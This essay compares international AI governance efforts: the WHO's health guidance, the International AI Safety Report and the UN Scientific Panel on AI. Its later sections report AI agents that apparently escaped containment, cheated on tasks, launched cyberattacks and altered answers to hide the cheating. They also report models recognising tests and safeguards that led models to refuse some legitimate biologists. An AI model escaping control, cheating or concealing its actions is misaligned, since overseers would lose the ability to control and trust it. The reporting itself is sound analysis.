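The WHO issued its guidance on large models in January 2024, about 14 months after the release of ChatGPT. It contains more than 40 recommendations, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*. The experts grouped the recommendations by who is able to act on them. For example, a technology company might train a model, a software firm might turn it into a tool for writing clinical notes, and a hospital might buy the tool. Only the technology company can choose the training data, so the experts thought it wrong to leave the hospital to deal with flaws in that data.

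The WHO's experts asked developers to train models on lawfully collected data, disclose what data they used, involve patients and clinicians in design, and pay a living wage to the workers who screen out violent or abusive material. They asked governments to assign a regulator to assess and approve models for health care, and to require independent audits after release. They asked hospitals and other buyers to avoid using models in unsuitable settings, warn users of known errors, and train their staff.

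The industry did not welcome some of these requests. The experts quoted OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the company withheld details of the model's training data, citing competition and safety. They called such secrecy inconsistent with the WHO's principle of transparency.

The experts were more cautious about liability. They offered governments the options of presuming that a model caused an injury, so that patients would not have to prove it, or imposing strict liability, which makes companies pay for harm regardless of fault. They warned that strict liability might discourage the use of better models. The European Commission proposed a presumption of causality in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

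### How few countries have rules

The best figures on national rules come from the WHO's European office, whose region stretches from Iceland to Central Asia. Fifty of its 53 states contributed to a report published in November 2025, according to The News' *WHO Europe warns AI in healthcare needs stronger safeguards* (2025). The table combines results from WHO/Europe, UN News and Stanciuc's *WHO warns Europe's AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible* (2026).

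| Finding in the WHO European Region | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| Use AI-assisted diagnostics | Nearly two-thirds |
| Cite legal uncertainty as a barrier to adoption | 86% (43 countries) |
| Cite cost as a barrier | 78% (39 countries) |
| Have a strategy to govern AI in health | About 8% (one in 12) |
| Have liability standards for AI in health | 8% |

Only four of the 50 countries (8 per cent) had liability rules for AI in health. Patients elsewhere may still be able to sue under ordinary rules on negligence or defective products, but they and their doctors cannot be sure how a court would apply those rules to an algorithm. Nearly all the governments thought clear liability rules, which the experts had discussed since 2021, would help them to adopt AI.

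UNRIC's *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible*, whose figures appear to cover the same region, reports that almost 40 per cent of countries have no ethical guidance on AI in health and fewer than half have checked whether their laws are adequate. Only one country in five teaches health professionals about AI before they qualify, and one in four trains them afterwards.

European Union members are further ahead in using the technology. In data the WHO collected between June 2024 and March 2025, 74 per cent of them used AI-assisted diagnostics and 63 per cent used chatbots to deal with patients, according to NDTV. All 27 said better patient care was a reason for developing AI. Governments reported these answers themselves, and a country counts as a user even if only one hospital has the software.

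In late 2025 the WHO's European office ran a five-week online forum with participants from 105 countries. They concluded that progress should be judged by how ready countries are to govern AI, not by how fast they deploy it (UNRIC, *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*). In September 2026 the WHO published recommendations for researchers, ethics committees, regulators and funders on the ethical review of health research that uses AI (WHO, 2026).

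### Who took up the advice

A joint focus group of the WHO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) approved the 2021 guidance at a meeting in Berlin in June 2022. The ITU labelled the approved document "informative" and kept it separate from ITU recommendations, which can contain mandatory provisions. In the United States, the federal patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet lists the guidance with a short summary, under the title *Ethics & Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*. Neither the approval nor the listing obliged hospitals or companies to do anything.

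It is hard to find clear cases of a ministry or regulator changing a rule because of the WHO's text, or independent evaluations of its uptake. Goodman and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "more efforts are needed" to get such norms into daily practice, and that programmers and governments still lacked specific tools to do this. The WHO's experts also used existing and proposed laws, including China's rules on generative AI and European data protection law, to frame their 2024 recommendations. A hospital rule that resembles the WHO's advice may therefore come from one of those laws instead.

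Practice has moved ahead of the advice most clearly with general chatbots. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. The experts had wanted a regulator to assess models used in health care, but a general chatbot can reach patients without going through a hospital or a medical regulator. The experts foresaw this problem, but their advice on it was unusually timid. They wrote that developers who can predict that people will use their model for health "may wish to ensure internal expertise", which a chatbot maker could do by hiring a few doctors.

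### The American withdrawal

On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, and the departure took effect a year later. The country had been the organisation's largest funder, and the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. It is unclear how much of that cut fell on its AI work.

The expert group does not depend on US membership of the WHO, because its members speak for themselves. Goodman and Alex John London, of Carnegie Mellon University, could serve as private citizens of a country outside the organisation. This does not apply to federal officials, because Trump's order recalled government staff who were working with the WHO. The FDA had an observer for the 2021 guidance, and by the time of the 2024 guidance it had approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, experience that few regulators can match.

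The WHO has continued this work with other partners. The European Commission funded its 2026 report on the 27 EU states, *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*. In September 2026 the WHO, the ITU and the UN's intellectual property agency held the third meeting of their Global Initiative on AI for Health in Hangzhou, China. More than 700 people from 41 countries attended, according to WebWire's *Advancing AI for health*.

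### The four tests

Agreement was probably easier because the subject was medicine. The experts did not have to settle the broader question of whether states may use AI for surveillance or war. Doctors in rival countries already accept duties to avoid harm and obtain consent, and most health systems have licensing bodies, drug regulators and ethics committees. The experts could recommend that these institutions take on AI without having to argue for new ones. But these institutions belong to national governments, so the WHO can only advise them. It cannot inspect a hospital, withdraw a product or compensate a patient.

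The group's composition also let the experts be blunt, because neither the companies that would have to disclose their training data nor the finance ministries that would pay for new regulators had a vote on the recommendations. But this also means that the people who accepted the agreement gave up very little.

The 2024 recommendations pass the test of specificity because an outsider could check whether a government requires audits after release or whether a developer has published its data sources. The six principles fail it, as would the vaguer passages on liability and general chatbots on their own.

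Specialists from China and the United States put their names to both texts, which partly meets the test of acceptance by rivals. But they did so as individuals, on a subject that does not much divide their governments, and competing AI companies did not accept either text.

The WHO's guidance has so far failed the test of traceable change. The 2021 principles shaped the 2024 guidance, but the same group wrote both, and the survey offers no evidence that governments acted because of either text. With one and a half passes, the WHO's guidance is further from a substantive agreement than the OECD's or UNESCO's. The principles on their own are close to rhetorical, but the recommendations on large models are not, because a company that keeps its training data secret is plainly acting against them.

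## An assessment led by one chair: the International AI Safety Report

The WHO's experts told governments and companies what they ought to do, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* describes what researchers know about general-purpose AI and its risks without making such recommendations. The process for settling disagreements also differs, because the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, can overrule the advisers whom governments nominate.

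### How the chair and the governments divide the work

Governments called for the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The British government then supplied a secretariat to run the project and commissioned Bengio as chair, who had won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. The rules, published three months later in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording.

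Each country at the summit could nominate one person to an advisory panel, which meets at least twice while the writers prepare a report. Bengio and the secretariat try to bring the panel to consensus, and if they fail, Bengio decides. Members who still disagree when they see the near-final text can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The rules require the writers to explain where experts disagree and why.

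Many of the panel's members work for the governments that nominated them, so governments see the text early and can argue about it. The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* includes Canada's chief science adviser, a senior Singaporean regulator and the official in charge of Israel's AI infrastructure plan, alongside professors from Brazil, China and India. Japan nominated Sony's chief technology officer. Members are also supposed to promote the findings at home.

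More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Outside specialists read the early chapters. The writers then sent a combined draft to the government nominees, civil-society groups and senior advisers such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed the draft. According to Bengio and colleagues, the writers used this feedback "where appropriate", so companies could point out errors but not delete findings.

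This procedure is fast. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025 and came out on 3 February 2026, whereas UNESCO's member states needed months to negotiate a text that experts had already drafted. The drawback is that governments are not committed to the findings in the way they are to the IPCC's summaries.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a middle course for the UN's planned panel. An advisory council could have amended the text with the support of two-thirds of its members. It would then have approved the whole report, by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds vote if not. The aim was to win political support without giving any one country a veto, though a large enough bloc could still have weakened a finding.

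The report also depends heavily on one government. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries found a long-term international home for it. A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute was still running it, with help from Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works.

### Four publications before the second edition

The rules called for two publications in 2024. The interim report appeared in May, six months after Bletchley, and the full report on 29 January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The full report was a month late but in time for the next summit, in Paris. In December 2024, after the writers had finished, OpenAI announced strong test results for a model called o3, and Bengio added a note about them under his own name. He could hardly have done this if 30 governments had needed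 to approve the text.

One report a year proved too slow, so on 15 October 2025 Bengio, Clare and others published the first of two short "Key Updates". It covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

The 2026 edition cites about 1,450 sources. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable models.

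### Who nominated advisers in 2026, and who did not

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries nominated advisers, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. Nine of the countries are in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Ukraine) and nine are in Asia and the Pacific (China, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Indonesia, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand). Four are in the Americas (Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Chile), three are in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and four are in the Middle East (Israel, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates).

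The United States was on the panel for the first edition. In July 2025 the British list still included an American nominee, Abby Warren, a senior lawyer at the Department of Commerce. When the second edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it, though he said it had commented on earlier drafts.

The American government gave no public reason, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to a journalist's request for comment. The United States had also left the WHO and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, so a general retreat from international bodies is a plausible explanation. No public evidence rules out an objection to particular findings.

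The American decision had little effect on the text. American delegates could only comment and then leave their country off the list, whereas the IPCC's procedure would have let them contest the summary line by line. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped to write the report, and the leading American AI companies reviewed it. But the panel no longer had official nominees from both the United States and China.

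### What the writers state firmly and what they leave open

Bengio and colleagues are confident that criminals and state-backed hackers use AI in real attacks. They cite a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which an AI system working on its own found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a break-in, with people stepping in only at critical points.

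The International AI Safety Report is much less certain that AI has increased the total number of attacks or the damage they do. Recorded attacks have risen, but defenders may also have become better at detecting them. The report also leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more, since an AI system that finds a flaw can help one person exploit it and another repair it.

OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of the experts who took a test of practical laboratory knowledge, which involved working out what had gone wrong in virology procedures. The test did not measure whether such advice would help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers try to answer that question with "uplift studies", which give some people an AI model and others only the internet, and compare how well the two groups do at a task.

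Early uplift studies found little or no benefit from AI, but they were small and used models that soon became outdated. A newer study by Anthropic found that a model without safeguards helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. The stand-ins are necessary because a realistic experiment might break national security laws or the treaty banning biological weapons. Some experts still think novices would struggle to get the equipment and materials and carry out the complicated procedures, and the report does not settle the matter.

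The measurements of coding ability are more precise. At the end of 2025, AI agents could finish software tasks that take a skilled person about 30 minutes with an 80 per cent success rate. At a 50 per cent success rate, they could finish tasks of just over two hours. The length of the tasks had been doubling about every seven months. Bengio and colleagues calculated that, if this continued, agents would complete tasks of several hours with 80 per cent success by 2027, and tasks of several days by 2030. They warned that the test tasks were tidier than real work.

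They also report a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among "superforecasters", generalists with a good record of prediction. Both groups thought such an acceleration unlikely, but policymakers would probably prepare differently depending on which estimate they used.

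The OECD set out four scenarios for AI progress to 2030. If progress stalls, people will still need to give AI systems detailed prompts and check their work. If progress continues at its recent pace, AI systems will do many professional tasks that take a person a month. The OECD calls all four scenarios plausible and does not say how likely each is.

The table gives some of their other findings.

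| Subject | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | In experiments, AI-written text can change beliefs as well as human-written text | How well the results carry over to real life, where such use is not yet widespread |
| Jobs | No effect on overall employment so far; signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing | Whether new jobs will make up for lost ones |
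| Programmers' productivity | Some studies find that AI assistants speed up work by 20–30% | One study found that experienced programmers were 19% slower on complex tasks, though they believed they were faster |
| Cultural knowledge | In one study, models answered 79% of questions on everyday life in the US correctly but 12% on Ethiopia | How fast developers will close the gap |
| Biological AI tools | Only 3% of 375 tools in one survey had any safeguards | How much the tools help people without training |

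### Findings that later evidence has overtaken

The figures for coding were out of date within ten months. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It found that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows tenfold in a year, compared with roughly threefold if it doubles every seven months.

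The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, half the time. A year earlier, the figure was just over two hours. METR used new and harder tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Bengio and colleagues had expected models to complete tasks of several days by 2030. That forecast now looks much too cautious, although it required a higher success rate. They had also said most experts agreed that AI could not carry out independent projects lasting several days. The OECD's first scenario, in which capabilities barely improve after 2025, has already proved wrong for software, although progress could still stall later.

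Events also overtook the report's statement that nobody had reported a real cyberattack that an AI system carried out from start to finish without human help. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September 2026, described AI agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Bengio said that leading companies had developed these agents.

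The same events bear on the finding that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way for people to regain it. The incidents in the speech do not obviously meet this definition, but they come closer to it than readers of the report would have expected in February. The European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

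### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. Acting early may lock in rules that are ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may allow harm that rules could have prevented.

Biological risk is an example of this dilemma. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards to stop them helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI acknowledged that it was acting without "definitive evidence" that its model could give a novice meaningful help. Anthropic also acted without proof, since it could neither show nor rule out that its model had crossed the danger threshold. The safeguards took some extra work and probably led the models to refuse some requests from legitimate biologists.

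Acting early can do more harm in cybersecurity, so a policy that is sensible for biology may backfire there. If a developer stops its model from answering questions about software flaws, it also hampers the people who repair them, while attackers can switch to a model they download and run themselves. The dilemma describes the two possible mistakes but doesn't establish which is worse for a government to make, so both a campaigner for urgent regulation and a company opposed to it can cite it.

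One partial solution is for developers to decide in advance what they will do if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they planned to manage such risks. These promises are mostly voluntary and depend on reliable tests, which are becoming harder to run because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

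The idea has spread to the UN. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN Scientific Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. This shorter version omits the risk of acting too early.

### Who has used the report

The governments that commissioned the report mainly wanted it for their AI summits. The interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, and the second edition was due to inform discussions at the AI Impact Summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote a foreword linking safety to fair access to computing power and data. It is much harder to find a summit commitment that governments would not have made without the report.

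Governments have also passed on the findings. *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises the second edition for Australian readers and names Liming Zhu of the national science agency as the country's adviser. It gives officials a reliable summary but does not commit Australia to anything.

The clearest link between the report and a law is in California. In 2025 a group of experts convened by the state's governor drew on the first edition in its advice on the most advanced models, and that advice shaped SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Two of the group's lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, later helped write the report's 2026 edition. However, the group also used many other sources, and the state legislature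 had debated a stricter bill in 2024, before the first full edition was published.

### Objections to the choice of risks and of writers

The narrower scope leaves out harms that already affect people, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy. The writers reply that scientific understanding is weakest at the frontier, so a careful review is most useful there, and that the UN's panel covers the broader subjects. This division of labour is reasonable, and the 2026 edition still deals with fraud, fake intimate images and jobs. But a minister who reads only this report will get an unbalanced picture of how AI affects people.

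Some scientists object to the attention that extreme risks receive. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S." The International AI Safety Report does not claim that AI will destroy humanity. It treats loss of control as a possibility on which evidence is limited, and may even have been too reassuring about it before the incidents of 2026. LeCun's objection applies more to Bengio's own warnings than to the report.

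Bengio's public role is a more serious problem. He told the Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI companies had no convincing technical solutions. Despite these strong views, he chose the writers and had the final say on a supposedly neutral review. Many of the writers also come from organisations that specialise in the risks of advanced AI, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI.

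On the other hand, the writers include Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, and the senior advisers include his colleague Arvind Narayanan. Both are well known for arguing that AI is a normal technology that will change society gradually. Readers can also check the text against its published sources. The forecasts that turned out least accurate underestimated AI's abilities, which is not what one would expect if Bengio had pushed his writers to exaggerate.

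The writers are also mostly Western. Apart from Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing and Singapore, the writers named in 2026 worked independently or for organisations in Europe and North America. The 29 countries' advisers and the reviewers partly compensate for this, but reviewers can only respond to questions that others chose.

Some of the evidence in the International AI Safety Report comes from the companies that sell the models. These companies have commercial reasons to play down danger, and perhaps also to play it up, since a model that alarms security experts will impress customers. The report marks industry sources with an asterisk so that readers can discount them. Independent measurements are often unavailable because developers keep much of the relevant information private.

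### The four tests

Many of the findings are specific enough to be refuted. METR could show that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was no longer doubling every seven months, but nobody could have refuted a statement that progress was rapid. The scenarios for 2030 are too broad to refute.

The report is not evidence that developers or governments accepted a conclusion against their interests. Its warning that safety tests are becoming less reliable is unwelcome to developers, but they only reviewed the draft, and neither they nor governments had to accept it.

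The report partly meets the test of acceptance by rivals. China nominated an adviser, and researchers who disagree strongly about the dangers of AI worked on the same text. But the nominated advisers commented on the text without approving it, and the United States did not take part in 2026.

The International AI Safety Report earns another half a pass for traceable change. Its findings contributed to the advice behind California's law, and the UN's panel has taken up the evidence dilemma, but no government has clearly changed a policy because of the report alone. Its total of two passes falls short of a substantive agreement. The OECD's principles have the same total, although governments adopted their vague statements and none has adopted the precise ones in Bengio's report.

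## How a UN advisory body led to a standing Scientific Panel

Only 29 countries nominated advisers to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and the British government still runs its secretariat. The UN set out to create a scientific body that would belong to all 193 member states. It first asked a temporary group of experts what institutions the world needed. Governments then argued for more than a year over who would control the new panel and sit on it.

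### What the Advisory Body recommended

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, announced the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then in charge of Spain's digital policy, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. Other members included employees of Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, academics from China and Russia, and critics of the industry such as the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane. The WHO's expert group, by contrast, had no listed members from technology companies.

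The members published an interim report in December 2023 and asked for comments. By September 2024 they had received more than 250 written submissions, held 18 expert discussions on particular subjects and consulted over 2,000 people.

In August 2024 the UN's technology office also polled AI experts for the group, asking how concerned they were that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. Of the 348 people who replied, from 68 countries, about seven in ten were concerned or very concerned. Common worries included damage to reliable information and the use of AI in war by states. The UN had invited people from its own networks, so the poll does not show what AI researchers in general thought. It also measured how worried people were about harm, not how likely they thought it was, so someone who feared an unlikely catastrophe could give the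 same answer as someone who expected a steady rise in fraud.

The Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. The body considered recommending an international AI agency with its own powers but decided against it for now. The table lists the report's seven recommendations and what happened to each.

| Recommendation | What the experts proposed | Position in December 2026 | Result |
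|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Independent experts who report every year and publish research digests every quarter | 40 members in office; one report a year, with extra briefs if they choose | Real |
| Policy dialogue | Governments and others meet twice a year | One meeting a year, of up to two days | Diluted |
| Standards exchange | Standards bodies, companies and scientists agree on definitions and look for gaps | An online database of standards, run by the ITU and its partners | Diluted |
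| Capacity development network | Linked centres provide training, computing power and data | The General Assembly encourages UN agencies to cooperate on training and other help | Diluted |
| Global fund for AI | Donors pay for computing power and skills in countries that lack them | A proposal without a fund | Stalled |
| Global AI data framework | Common principles for the data used to train AI | A UN working group on data governance in general | Lapsed as a separate AI project |
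| AI office | A small office in the UN Secretariat coordinates all this | The UN's existing digital office does some of the work | Diluted |

Governments accepted the ideas that required meetings and reports but held back on those that required money. In February 2026 Guterres was still asking for the fund, with a target of $3 billion, in his speech *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence* (Guterres, 2026). Five months later the fund was still only a proposal, according to *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026).

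The scientific panel was the cheapest of the larger ideas, because its members work unpaid and it needs no laboratories. Its low cost probably helped it more than any argument for it.

### How much credit the Advisory Body deserves

On 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its final report, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact at a summit in New York. In it they decided to establish a scientific panel on AI and start a yearly discussion between governments, now called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington describes the panel as "the direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation (Minkara, 2026).

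The connection was probably looser, judging by the dates. The compact's first draft, in April 2024, already included a panel and a yearly dialogue, so the idea for them could not have come from the final report, which was published later. It could have come from the interim report, which had called for regular expert assessments of AI, but other people had been calling for an "IPCC for AI" for years. The Advisory Body's main contribution was probably to show that specialists from the United States, China and Russia could support the same idea.

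### The argument over government guidance

The compact left open who would choose the panel's members and whom the panel would answer to. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations and rewrote the text several times between February and August 2025. The table shows how the governments' role changed.

| Text | Who chooses the experts | Governments' role in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, February | A selection committee oversees open nominations | The yearly dialogue can suggest topics |
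| Zero draft, March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts | The General Assembly elects 40 advisers, who contribute to the reports |
| First revision, May | A committee of 20, half of them elected by governments | A "Plenary on AI" of governments meets twice a year and gives input |
| Second revision, June | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names and the General Assembly appoints them | One discussion a year with the General Assembly |
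| Final resolution, August | As in the second revision | Up to two discussions a year with the General Assembly |

The March and May versions appear in CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The Plenary on AI would have been the closest equivalent to the IPCC's governing body of member governments, but the proposal lasted less than three weeks.

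Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that his bloc wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel's administration and procedures, and more say in nominating experts. He says richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might influence the panel. Oweke was a party to the dispute, but public statements fit his account. When the General Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries and China, said they had shown "considerable flexibility". The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, said the EU had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first.

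Countries that neither build advanced AI nor employ many of the people who study it had reason to fear that a panel they could not influence would concentrate on rich countries' problems. Governments are also more likely to use findings when they helped choose the questions. But governments that write a panel's procedures can give themselves the right to approve its conclusions, as they did at the IPCC. The developing countries thought governments could guide the panel's administration without eventually influencing its findings, while the richer countries did not want to take that risk.

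In return, the developing countries got concessions on the panel's membership. The July draft had dropped any mention of government nominations, but under the final resolution the Secretary-General must give these nominations "due consideration". The resolution also allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and requires one co-chair to be from a developing country.

Governments also cut back the panel's tasks. Under the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel was to issue early warnings about fast-moving technologies and "initiate targeted research" on what poorer countries lacked. The March draft, which the business group ICC (2025) reproduced with its comments, would have had the panel identify biases in AI models. The final resolution limits the panel to synthesising and analysing existing research. The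 UN's website still calls it a "global early-warning system", but it can only warn about dangers that others have already studied.

### What the resolution left out

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on AI without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States could have forced a vote, as it did at the same meeting on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It was the only country to vote against that text.

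The resolution has no rules of procedure and does not specify how the panel should choose evidence, who should review its drafts or what happens when members disagree. Oweke says that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague text "out of political expediency".

The members had to work out how to organize themselves while writing their first report. Bengio described the arrangement to the General Assembly in June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members had formed seven working groups, on subjects from economics to child safety, and everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions. The whole panel met online every week and once in person, in Madrid in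 April.

These arrangements explain how the members divided the work but not how they resolved disputes. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told the Assembly that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center". She said governments should treat the report as the minimum of the panel's concern. By that account, a determined minority can keep a strong finding out of the report, much as a government can at the IPCC.

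In February, Britain asked the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. In July, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden were still asking for the same things (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*).

The negotiators spent more effort on excluding military AI, and tightened the exclusion in stages. In early June 2025, the draft mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the compact. In the third revision, the drafters wrote that the resolution "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. From the UN General Assembly's July draft onwards, the text limits the panel's own activities to the non-military domain.

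Civilian and military AI are hard to separate because soldiers and office workers can use the same general-purpose model. The panel may assess how well a model finds flaws in software, which matters to armies as well as banks, but may not examine how an army uses the model to choose targets. Many experts in the Advisory Body's poll had worried about this kind of use. Excluding military AI probably made it easier for the United States, China and Russia to accept the resolution, since all three are developing it and none had to open its programmes to scrutiny.

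### Choosing 40 members

The UN invited applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, so about one applicant in 65 succeeded. Guterres said that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office had independently reviewed the candidates (Newsday, 2026). The review was independent of governments but not of the UN, since all three bodies belong to the UN and the digital office now coordinates the panel's secretariat.

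The 19 women and 21 men have 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the maximum. But some members work outside their home countries. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the members from Senegal, Iran, and Saint Kitts and Nevis at American universities, and those from Egypt, Nigeria and Burkina Faso at universities in Switzerland, Canada and Luxembourg. The last of these also co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. These scientists may know their home countries well, but the panel has fewer people working in developing countries than their nationalities suggest.

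### The vote of February 2026

Guterres's list needed the General Assembly's approval. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

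The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the panel went well beyond what the UN was entitled or equipped to do. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the United States wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying "to regulate or stifle" new technologies. Lovelace also told the Assembly that her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and she criticized the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members.

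The objection about regulation does not fit the resolution, which gives the panel no regulatory powers. The fear of authoritarian influence is also hard to reconcile with the panel's membership. Two of its 40 members are Chinese and one is Russian, and no published rule lets any of them veto the report alone. The complaint about transparency is stronger. The UN published its criteria and the names of the successful candidates, but outsiders cannot tell why it chose one qualified applicant over another.

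The United States had accepted the panel's terms of reference less than six months earlier, under the same president, and the terms had not changed. The US position had since hardened, and in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine's delegate said his close links with Russian institutions, including a role managing a leading state-owned bank, raised a possible conflict of interest. The UN's list partly confirms these links. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, but he is responsible for its work on "human-centric AI" rather than for the whole bank. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Sberbank develops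 AI models and the Russian state controls it, so he has both a commercial and a political interest in the panel's conclusions.

### Company employees on the panel

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, and the UN's list confirms this. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses.

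The count of four leaves out several commercial interests besides Neznamov's. Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientist. Jian Wang, who now directs a Chinese research laboratory, founded the cloud-computing business of Alibaba, a leading Chinese developer of AI models. Several academics on the panel have founded smaller companies.

The panel has good reason to include people from industry, since developers know things about advanced models that they do not publish, and without them the panel would have to guess more often. But members cannot easily set aside an employer's interests when the panel discusses, for example, whether a few firms have too much power. This risk is greatest where one member can weaken the wording without anyone outside the panel noticing.

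The resolution addresses conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure. The June draft encouraged candidates to declare their interests, but within weeks the negotiators changed "encourages" to "requires". Candidates must declare financial, professional and personal interests when they apply, and members must keep their declarations up to date. The resolution does not require the UN to publish the declarations, and it does not say who should judge them or when a member should withdraw from a discussion.

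Each panel member has the status of a UN "expert on mission" and has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). This safeguard would stop an employer from dictating a member's position, but it cannot remove a shared outlook or a financial stake.

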